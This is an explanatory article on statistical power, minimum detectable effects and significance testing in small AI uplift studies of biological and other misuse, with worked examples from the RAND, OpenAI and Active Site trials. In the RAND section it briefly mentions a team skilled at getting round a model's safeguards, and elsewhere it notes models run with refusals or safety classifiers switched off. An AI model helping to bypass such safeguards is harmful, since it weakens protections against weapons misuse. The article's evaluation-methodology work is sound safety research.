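# Statistical power and minimum detectable effects in small AI uplift studies

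## What uplift studies are and why most are small

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers usually give the AI system to a random half of the participants, leave the other half with ordinary tools such as a search engine, set everyone the same task and compare the results. They have run such studies on programmers, customer-service staff and law students, mostly to learn whether AI is useful at work. Other studies examine misuse, testing whether a chatbot helps someone plan a biological attack or break into a computer network beyond what they could already do with the internet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed people who run both kinds of study. They call the name a bit of a misnomer, since not every "uplift" study finds that AI access improves anything.

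Misuse studies matter more now than they did a few years ago because AI developers can no longer rely on benchmarks, a cheaper kind of evidence, for reassurance. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that the model answers alone. When models did worse than experts on biology questions, they seemed unlikely to turn an amateur into a threat, but models have since overtaken the experts. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the largest public trial in this field, wrote in a February 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice with such a model could do anything new at a laboratory bench, and finding out required trials with novices in a laboratory.

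Many uplift studies have few participants. When a study of a few dozen people finds "no significant difference", the AI may have given no help, or it may have helped quite a lot but the study was too small to distinguish the effect from chance. Telling these two cases apart takes a few statistical ideas, which one made-up study is enough to illustrate.

### A made-up study of forty people

Suppose researchers recruit 40 volunteers and ask each of them to repair a planted fault in a practice computer network within a day. They randomly assign 20 to the AI arm, which can use a chatbot and the internet, and 20 to the control arm, which can use only the internet. They have announced beforehand that their main conclusion will rest on the share of each arm that repairs the network, which is called the primary outcome. Nine people in the AI arm (45%) and four in the control arm (20%) succeed.

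Researchers can measure that gap in several ways. Subtracting one success rate from the other gives a risk difference of 25 percentage points. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad.) Dividing one rate by the other gives a risk ratio of 2.25. The odds ratio divides the odds of success instead, which are 9 to 11 in the AI arm and 4 to 16 in the control arm, and comes to 3.3. These measures are not interchangeable. A rise from 2% to 4.5% also has a risk ratio of 2.25, but its risk difference is only 2.5 points. A reader who takes an odds ratio of 3.3 to mean "three times as likely to succeed" overestimates the effect. When graders mark work on a scale instead of pass or fail, researchers compare average scores. They often divide the difference by the standard deviation of individual scores (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average) to get a standardized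 effect.

To judge whether nine against four is good evidence that the chatbot helped, the standard procedure starts from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the chatbot made no difference. On that assumption, the same 13 people would have repaired the network whichever arm they were in, and random assignment alone determined how many of them ended up in each arm. Of all the ways to split 40 people into two groups of 20, 8.8% put nine or more of the 13 in the AI arm. This percentage is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the AI as the one that occurred, if the null hypothesis were true. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the chatbot made no difference, but it can't be that, because the calculation assumes that the chatbot made no difference.

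The count above is a one-sided test because it includes only deals that favour the AI. A two-sided test also includes deals that are equally lopsided against it, and gives 17.6% here. A one-sided test suits researchers who care only whether AI helps. They are more likely to detect a benefit with it, but they cannot use it to show that the AI hindered people.

Researchers fix a threshold in advance, usually 5%, and declare uplift only if the p-value falls below it. The threshold caps the false alarm rate, or alpha, the probability of declaring uplift when there is none. With a p-value of 8.8%, the researchers in the example must report "no significant difference", although the AI arm succeeded at more than twice the rate of the control arm. One more success in the AI arm, ten instead of nine, would have lowered the p-value to 4.8%, and they would have declared uplift.

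The opposite mistake is to miss uplift that exists. Suppose the true success rates among all similar volunteers are 45% and 20%. An exact calculation shows that a study with 20 people in each arm, using the one-sided test at 5%, would detect uplift only 41% of the time. This 41% is the study's power, and the remaining 59% is its miss rate, or beta. Power depends on the size of the effect, so calling a study "well powered" is meaningless unless the effect is specified. The same 40 people would give far more power to detect a jump from 20% to 80%. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power to detect whichever effect they think is worth detecting.

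A study can also report a range around its estimate, based on the standard error. This is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth due to chance in who took part and which group they were assigned to. For the 25-point difference, it is about 14 points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +53 points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95% of repeated studies. The interval is much more useful than "not significant" because it shows that the results from the forty volunteers are compatible with a chatbot that slightly lowers success, as well as one that raises it from one person in five to nearly three in four. Narrowing the range takes many more participants, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. With 160 volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would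 run from 11 to 39 points.

Intervals for ratios are read the same way, except that 1, rather than 0, means no effect. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1. Uplift studies can and do detect large benefits from AI, but small studies have difficulty detecting moderate ones.

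### How large the real studies are

Three public studies of biological misuse come up often. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which RAND, an American research institute, had teams of researchers write attack plans with or without a chatbot. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a trial in which biologists and students answered questions about biological threats, half of them with GPT-4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. Novices did hands-on laboratory work with or without LLM assistance, and the two arms did not differ significantly on the primary outcome.

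| Study | People | AI arm | Control arm | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND exercise (Mouton and colleagues) | 36 in the main comparison, 45 in all | 8 teams | 4 teams | Wrote a plan, up to 80 hours per person |
| OpenAI 2024 study (OpenAI) | 100 | 25 experts, 25 students | 25 experts, 25 students | Answered written tasks in one session of up to 5 hours |
| Active Site trial (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | 77 | 76 | Laboratory work, 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks |

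Uplift studies vary widely in size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and three had more than 1,000. Compared with these, the OpenAI 2024 study is about average in size and the Active Site trial is fairly large. But only seven of the 16 studies concerned worst-case misuse. The others included work in fields such as software engineering and medicine, where participants don't need background checks. The sample also depends on who agreed to be interviewed. The researchers approached 53 experts, 16 accepted, and only one of those worked at an AI company. The median of 110 therefore probably overstates the typical size of misuse studies, and it has little bearing on the trials that AI companies run in-house.

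Those in-house trials are hard to assess from outside. Developers publish some of their results in system cards or model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Paskov and colleagues, published results often leave out key details of method for safety reasons, with Anthropic as one example. One of their interviewees complained that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned something elaborate. Hong and colleagues give at least a rough indication for hands-on laboratory work. They describe the studies before theirs, including one that Anthropic reported in 2025, as rare pilots that were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

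The number of participants can also make a study seem more informative than it is. When almost everyone fails a task, nearly all the information about whether AI helped comes from the few who succeed. In the Active Site trial, only nine of the 153 participants met the criteria for the primary outcome. In the RAND exercise, the number of participants is misleading because people worked in teams.

### RAND's twelve teams

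Mouton and colleagues studied whether the chatbots of summer 2023 made a biological attack by a non-state group more feasible than the internet already did. They wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, one also had a model the report calls LLM A, and one also had a different model, LLM B. Eight of the twelve teams therefore had AI and four did not. The suggested mix for a team was a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone experienced with language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

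Each team submitted one written plan. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then graded the plans, each on their own subject, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). They first scored alone, then met for two days to discuss the scores. For each plan, the person with the lowest score explained their score, the person with the highest responded, and everyone submitted a final mark. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational marks into a viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). This penalizes uneven plans, because a plan with an excellent delivery scheme but unworkable biology isn't a threat. Marks of 3 and 3 give 3, for example, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2.

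Plans from teams with AI averaged 3.30 and plans from teams without it averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored slightly above the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored somewhat below them, but neither difference was close to statistically significant. No plan reached the "satisfactory" band, which begins at 7.

The sample size for this comparison is twelve, because the 36 participants worked in teams of three, and each team spent seven weeks on one plan that received one score. A bad idea from the strategist would lower the whole team's score. Giving each member the team's score and treating the 36 as separate participants would cut the standard error from about 0.46 points to 0.25 without adding any information. Walsh (2024), who discussed the study's limitations in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counts 15 groups of three, which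 is also right because it includes three more teams, all of which had AI. Mouton and colleagues left those teams out of the main comparison because their members had different backgrounds.

Two of the three extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of the fifteen. The third team was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. (Fewer graders marked that plan, and it wasn't discussed at the two-day meeting, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.) After reading the chat logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed this team's success to diligent reading of the scientific literature, with little contribution from the model. They concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had AI. Such large differences between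 teams make the effect of AI harder to measure, because they inflate the standard error when there are only twelve teams.

The published account of the exercise's main comparison gives the difference and the p-value but no interval. The twelve team scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.25 to +0.80 points, so the data don't exclude a true benefit of 0.8 points, which is most of a step on the nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0. This matches the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant. If AI truly added 1.0 points, the study would miss the effect roughly half the time, because the observed difference would fall below that threshold. Mouton and colleagues also estimate that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Calculating from the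 team scores gives about eleven times for a one-sided test and sixteen for a two-sided one, and even then the study would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time.

The RAND report concedes that the sample was small and that "our results do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But it states much more firmly, as its headline finding, that attack planning was beyond what the models of the day could assist with. Walsh quotes the published conclusion as saying that LLMs "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by a non-state actor. Twelve plans are too few to support that conclusion. Mouton and colleagues did have other grounds for their view, chiefly the chat logs and the debriefings, in which teams with LLM A complained that it refused so many questions that they went back to Google. That is decent evidence about two particular chatbots with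 their safeguards on, but it comes from observing the teams, not from the significance test.

### Why researchers don't simply recruit more people

The most unusual obstacle is that participants can learn dangerous information. Biosecurity researchers call harm that could come from spreading certain knowledge an information hazard. When OpenAI set the size of its 2024 study, it tried to expose as few people as possible without compromising the study. Each run of such an evaluation creates a new group of people who know more about making biological threats, and the total grows as other developers run their own versions. OpenAI also built each of its five tasks around a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers to make one weapon. The company acknowledges that information hazards, cost and time limited the study to 100 people, which was enough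 to detect only very large effects.

Vetting and security also make these studies harder to scale up than online surveys. OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks, had everyone sign a non-disclosure agreement, and trained them in confidentiality and in research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The experts worked at a secure site with a proctor watching and their phones taken away, and some of them used a version of GPT-4 that does not refuse dangerous questions.

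Suitable participants are also scarce and busy. Actual would-be attackers, whose abilities matter most here, won't sign up, so researchers look for stand-ins. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that they had settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and others described accepting smaller samples to get better-matched or more reliable participants. Biosecurity has so few suitable people that one firm, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in both of the 2024 studies. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants, and it wrote, taught and graded the tasks for OpenAI. Team designs make the shortage worse, because each data point requires several people. In the RAND study, three people spending up to 80 hours each could put 240 hours of skilled work into one data point.

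Laboratory studies also have to provide a laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave their participants access to a fully equipped one for 39 four-hour sessions. If all 153 had attended every session, that would have come to nearly 24,000 person-hours of lab time, under safety rules and with somebody recording the results. According to Righetti's essay for METR, the whole trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. He thinks a shortage of talent, above all of people who are good at operations, is a tighter limit than money. The cost is comparable to that of building leading biology benchmarks (he gives $2.9 million for one and an estimated $0.4 million for another), and most of it is fixed, so adding another AI model for the same recruits to use is straightforward. But four people worked on little else for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit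 the participants and run the study. He expects later trials to go faster, which seems plausible given how much of that year was spent doing things for the first time.

Release schedules also keep studies small. A developer typically has days, or at most a few weeks, between finishing a model and planning its release, and a careful trial takes longer than that. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was under way. A team that wants an answer before release therefore tends to run a short study with whichever participants it can find quickly. It also cannot reuse the answer for the next model, because a human study, unlike a benchmark, needs new participants every time. Righetti proposes running large trials on a separate track, perhaps twice a year, instead of trying to fit one into every release, and using benchmarks to fill the gaps. He adds that this works only where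 a developer could still tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

More money, more practice or better planning would remove some of these limits. They wouldn't remove the limit on how many people should learn dangerous material, at least for tasks where that is a worry, so small studies are likely to remain part of the evidence. Researchers disagree about how to use them. Some think nobody should claim that an AI system gives uplift until a significance test has shown it. A stricter view is that the developer must show that uplift is below a limit set before the data came in. Others would estimate the size of the uplift, with a probability for each possible size, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. And some would use a small study mainly to observe how uplift arises, by following what participants ask the AI, what they do with its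 answers and where they get stuck.

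## The smallest effect a study of a given size can detect

Whatever a small study is for, researchers need to know how large an effect it could distinguish from chance, and they can work this out before recruiting anyone. Because power depends on the assumed effect, Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed fixing the power, usually at 80%, and finding the true effect at which the study reaches it. This is the study's minimum detectable effect. Despite its name, the study can also detect smaller effects, but with lower power.

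### Comparing average scores

Suppose graders mark everyone's work on a scale, and the researchers compare the average score of n₁ people in the AI arm with that of n₂ people in the control arm. Also suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of σ in both arms. The average of n scores has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the difference is therefore σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

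If the AI has no effect, the differences from many repeated studies form a bell curve centred on zero, and only 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard errors above it. A one-sided test at 5% therefore declares uplift when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. If the AI does have an effect, the bell curve has the same width but its centre is the true effect. For 80% of the curve to lie above the threshold, its centre must be 0.842 standard errors higher than the threshold. Adding the two distances gives

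minimum detectable effect = (1.645 + 0.842) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

or about 2.49 standard errors. With 25 people in each arm, the square root comes to 0.283, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.70 standard deviations.

The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Going from 25 to 50 people per arm doubles the cost of a study but lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 0.70 to 0.50. The table applies the formula to several sample sizes. For each effect, the last column shows the share of the control arm that an average member of the AI arm would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

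| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Share of control arm outscored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 87% |
| 25 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 76 | 0.40 | 66% |
| 310 | 0.20 | 58% |

A study with ten people per arm can reliably detect only a very large effect, one where the typical AI user does better than nearly nine in ten people without AI. A trial the size of Active Site's could detect a moderate improvement in an average score. Nearly every misuse study so far has been too small to reliably detect an effect size of 0.2.

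The table slightly understates the minimum detectable effect for the smallest studies. The formula assumes σ is known, but researchers have to estimate it from their own participants' scores, and the estimate is rough when there are few participants. The usual remedy is Student's t-test, which sets a higher threshold when the sample is small. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.11 to 1.16 with ten people per arm and makes almost no difference with 76 per arm.

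The correction matters more for RAND's comparison of eight teams with AI and four without. The formula gives 1.52 standard deviations, and the t-test raises this to about 1.64. The figure is this high mainly because RAND had too few teams. Splitting them evenly, six against six, would have lowered the 1.52 only to 1.44. Bloom shows that a study's arms can be quite unequal without raising its minimum detectable effect much. He describes evaluators of a job training programme who put two-thirds of their sample in the treatment group because programme staff wanted few people left out.

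The minimum detectable effect of 1.64 standard deviations is about 1.2 points on RAND's nine-point scale. With a two-sided test, it would be 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues gave a lower figure, 1.0 points, because theirs is the threshold for significance, not the minimum detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate in a two-sided test needs to be only about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect to be significant.

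The minimum detectable effect depends on the number of people in each comparison, so it can be large even when the total sample is large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Comparing two halves of a sample that size would give a minimum detectable effect of 0.22. But the researchers analysed the four kinds of weapon separately, with 35 to 49 people in each experimental group. To learn whether the model helped people write a biological plan from scratch, they compared 49 people who had it with 90 who did not. The formula gives 0.44 for that comparison, and correcting for testing many outcomes raises it further. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons,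 but their study could easily have missed a modest improvement in the biological plans.

The multiplier of 2.49 also depends on the error rates that researchers choose. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, Bloom gives multipliers from 2.17 at 70% power to 2.93 at 90%. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift studies to have at least 95% power, which raises the multiplier to 3.29. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a false alarm rate of 0.5% when a study makes a novel claim. The multiplier is then 3.42 for a one-sided test with 80% power. Either standard would raise the minimum detectable effect of a study with 25 people per arm from 0.70 to more than 0.9.

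### Comparing success rates

Many misuse studies record only whether a participant succeeded. The same reasoning applies, but the standard error depends on the success rates. If a proportion p₁ of people would succeed with AI and p₂ without it, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). Since p₁ depends on the smallest detectable effect, researchers have to find that effect by trial and error.

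In a study with 25 people per arm and a task at which 4% (one person in 25) succeed without AI, the AI must raise the success rate to about 28%, a sevenfold increase, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At those rates, the standard error of the difference is 9.8 percentage points, and 2.49 times that is about 24 points, the gap between 4% and 28%. With 76 people per arm and a baseline of 6.6%, as in the control arm of the Active Site trial, the AI arm must reach about 20%. Hong and colleagues, who had expected far more people to finish, call the trial underpowered.

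Bloom's formula for success rates, a common shortcut, understates the minimum detectable effect when the baseline is near zero. It uses the control arm's variance for both arms, which is reasonable when the rates are middling and the effect is small. But a success rate near zero has very little variance, and that variance grows if the AI multiplies the rate. With 25 per arm and a 4% baseline, the formula gives a minimum detectable rate of 18%, while an exact calculation shows that the study would detect a rise to 18% only 29% of the time.

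Even the fuller formula underestimates the smallest detectable effect when successes are few, because it still approximates whole-number counts with a smooth bell curve. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, works with the counts themselves. Suppose four people in the whole 50-person study succeed, and all four had AI. Chance alone would put all four in the AI arm 5.5% of the time, so the result isn't significant at 5%. Five against none is significant (2.5%), and so is six against one (4.9%), but with two successes in the control arm the AI arm needs eight. Because the cutoff for significance must be a whole number of successes, the test's false alarm rate is usually well below 5%. If both arms truly had a 4% success rate, this study would raise a false alarm only about once in 900 attempts. This strictness also reduces power. The AI arm's true rate must be about 32%, not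 28%, for the exact test to have 80% power.

| People per arm | Success rate without AI | Rate needed with AI (bell curve) | Rate needed with AI (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 55% | 63% |
| 25 | 4% | 28% | 32% |
| 76 | 6.6% | 20% | 22% |

The first row is the made-up study of forty people who tried to repair a network. The chatbot would have had to more than triple the success rate for the study to detect the effect reliably. The researchers could have found this out beforehand with a few lines of code. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests simulating the study many times when a small sample may break the assumptions behind the formulas.

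When the target effect is a ratio, the sample size needed to detect it also depends on the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. With 25 people per arm and a 4% baseline, the exact test would detect a fivefold increase, to 20%, only 38% of the time. Reaching the 95% power they ask for would take roughly 85 people per arm by the bell-curve formula. With a 1% baseline, the same fivefold increase would take about 390 per arm, because a rise from 1% to 5% adds only 4 successes per 100 people. The hardest and most worrying tasks usually have low baselines, so a small study can miss even a large ratio on them.

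### What low power does to significant results

A small study can still find a significant effect, but its estimate of the effect's size is probably too large.

Suppose an AI system truly improves scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers test it with 25 people per arm. The standard error is 0.283, so an estimate is significant evidence of uplift only if it exceeds 1.645 times that, or about 0.47. An accurate estimate of 0.2 would not be significant, and any estimate that is significant overstates the effect more than twofold. Significant estimates average 0.62, about three times the true effect. The next table shows the same calculation for other study sizes, with the true effect held at 0.2.

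| People per arm | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 17% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 76 | 34% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 310 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, for magnitude, and call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio. For two-sided tests, they find that exaggeration is slight at 80% power (a ratio of 1.12) and becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, Type S errors, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign, also become a concern. If the AI helps, only a two-sided test can produce this error, because a one-sided test for uplift never counts a negative estimate as significant. With ten people per arm and a true benefit of 0.2, about one in nine significant two-sided results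 would show the AI making people perform worse.

Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of nearly 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%, a statistically significant difference. But factors known to influence the sex of children mostly change the proportion of girls by around one percentage point, and the standard error of the survey's estimate was 3.3 points. If attractiveness made a difference of one point, which they consider generous, significant results from a survey like this would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign nearly one time in five.

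Exaggerated estimates can also carry over into later research, because researchers often plan a second study around the effect that the first one reported. If they assumed that the average significant estimate of 0.62 was the true effect, the formula would give a sample size of 33 people per arm. With a true effect of 0.2, that second study would have about 20% power and would probably fail to replicate a real effect. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect should come from outside the study, such as from the wider literature. This is harder for uplift studies than for studies of sex ratios, because there are few earlier trials and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

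Statisticians disagree about how useful these error calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he wouldn't typically use them himself because he would rather not summarise data by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, because the original article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they are good for teaching, but that researchers would do better to report the critical effect size, meaning the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or to adjust the estimate for bias. For uplift studies, the critical effect size seems more practical because it doesn't require guessing the true effect. For example, if a study with 25 people per arm could not have reported a significant effect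 below 0.47, readers have reason to distrust an estimate of 0.5.

Over all repetitions of the study with 25 people per arm, significant or not, the estimates average 0.2, which is the true effect. Small studies don't overestimate effects in general. The bias appears when researchers, journals or companies pick out the significant results. Publishing every result with its interval would remove most of this bias.

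### Power after the results are in

When a study finds nothing significant, readers want to know whether it had enough power. A popular way to answer is to calculate the power the study would have if the true effect were equal to the observed one. Some statistical software reports this "observed power" automatically. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that it is no help in interpreting the result, because it is just the p-value in another form. In the simple one-sided test the paper analyses, a p-value of 5% always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and a larger p-value corresponds to lower observed power. Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, whatever the sample size.

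This mistake is easy to make with the made-up study of forty people. The study had 41% power if the true success rates were 45% and 20%, the same rates it observed. The 41% could help researchers plan a new study of a chatbot with that effect, but it adds no information about the finished study beyond the p-value of 8.8%.

Interpreting observed power also leads to a contradiction. Of two non-significant studies, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so the stronger evidence that there is an effect. Yet people who use observed power tend to reason that if a study had high power and its result was non-significant, there is probably no effect. In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, so its observed power for detecting uplift would be 2% or less, although the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 22%.

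That last figure is legitimate because the 22% doesn't come from the AI arm's results. A World Bank blog on development research recommends this approach, which uses the finished study's sample size and control-arm data but an effect chosen for its importance. Two economists applied it to trials of business training and found that most had low power to detect even a 50% increase in profits. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some other uses of observed effect sizes, but agrees that the observed power of a single test is usually uninformative.

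Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. Suppose a study with 25 people per arm has a minimum detectable effect of 0.70 standard deviations and finds a nonsignificant difference of 0.40. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.40 + 0.47, or 0.87, so a true effect of 0.80 is still compatible with the data, even though the study had an 88% chance of detecting an effect that large. If the study had instead found a difference of −0.10, the bound would be 0.37, and the data would be evidence against effects well below 0.70. The minimum detectable effect is the same in both cases because it describes the study's design. Researchers need the confidence interval to tell which effects are compatible with the data.

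## The view that uplift must be shown by a significance test

On one view, nobody should claim that an AI model helps people do something dangerous until a study has used a superiority test to reject the null hypothesis that the model gives no advantage. Medical researchers normally apply the same rule to a new drug, which they treat as unproven until a randomized trial shows that it beats the alternative. The strict version of the rule also requires researchers to publish their plan before collecting data (preregistration) and lets only one primary outcome decide the result.

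### Why a test, and why only one outcome

The rule is meant to limit false alarms. Developers release many models, so false alarms can accumulate even at a 5% threshold. If they ran 20 studies of models that gave no uplift, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. False claims could also make up far more than 5% of announced claims of uplift. Suppose one model in ten gives real uplift, and each study has 40% power, about as much as the made-up study of forty people. Out of 100 studies, four would detect real uplift and four or five would raise a false alarm, so more than half of the announcements would be wrong. A looser threshold would detect more of the real cases, but it would add false alarms faster.

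*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defends its stricter threshold of 0.5% for novel claims by arguing that early results in a young field set precedents. It also cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other researchers test them on new data. But the stricter threshold requires large samples. When researchers have no better benchmark, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the stricter threshold, with a one-sided test and 80% power, takes roughly 146 to 260 people per arm, more than almost any misuse study has had.

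False alarms matter because people act on them. A developer who believes a model helps attackers has reason to add filters, which also block legitimate questions. In his essay for METR, Righetti lists refusals to answer scientific questions as a drawback of safeguards, and he expects this drawback to grow as AI becomes more useful to science. He also thinks recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics probably took teams of engineers months to build. Adding such safeguards because of a chance result would be a waste, and it could make people less willing to believe the next warning.

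Preregistration and a single primary outcome deal with a different problem, selective reporting. A study of any length produces dozens of numbers, and some will favour the AI by luck. The Active Site trial found no significant difference on its primary outcome, but it had a p-value of 2.5% on one task among only those participants who had attended nearly every session. Researchers who were free to pick their main result afterwards could have announced that AI improves novices' laboratory skills. Under the rule, such a finding may justify another trial, but it doesn't demonstrate uplift.

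### How the Active Site trial worked

The Active Site trial is the fullest example of this approach. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices around Boston, accepting only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using LLMs, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned them to the two arms. The AI arm had the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. For the control arm, the researchers blocked LLMs on participants' devices and on the network.

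Over the eight weeks, participants worked alone. They were given a goal for each task but no protocols, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was the share of each arm that completed all three. Active Site explains in its plain-language account of the trial that it chose this outcome because a person who fails any one of the tasks cannot make a virus from start to finish.

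Hong and colleagues took several precautions against bias. Two couriers, who had no part in grading or analysis, collected the samples under coded names, and staff graded samples from both arms in mixed batches without knowing which arm each came from. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if, for example, people without AI were more likely to get discouraged and quit. Four control participants admitted to occasionally using AI tools to study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

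The researchers chose the size of the trial from pilot simulations. They assumed success rates on the three core tasks of 53%, 58.5% and 42% in the control arm, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% in the AI arm. They also assumed a moderate positive correlation between success on the first and third tasks. From these assumptions, they expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete all three. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 75 people per arm, and they aimed to recruit 160 in total in case some dropped out. Redoing the calculation of expected completion rates gives 39.4% rather than 40.4% for the AI arm, which would raise the required sample slightly.

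Before anyone knew the trial's results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked outsiders to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. If those had been the true rates, the trial would have had only about 70% power with the test it eventually used.

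Five of the 76 people in the control arm completed all three tasks, as did four of the 77 in the AI arm.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the power calculation | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
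| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The risk ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the p-value is 0.759. The p-value is high because the test is one-sided and the AI arm did slightly worse.

Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. This is true of the estimated ratio, which two more successes in the AI arm would have moved from 0.79 (apparent hindrance) to 1.18 (apparent help). But the test would still have been far from significant, because the AI arm had four successes and needed thirteen, given the five in the control arm.

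### Why the trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues recruited the planned number of people, but the core tasks proved much harder than they had expected from pilots and expert advice. In the control arm, 55% of participants grew cells successfully, close to the 53% assumed in the power calculation. But only 18% assembled the DNA correctly, compared with an assumed 58.5%, and only 12% produced the virus, compared with an assumed 42%.

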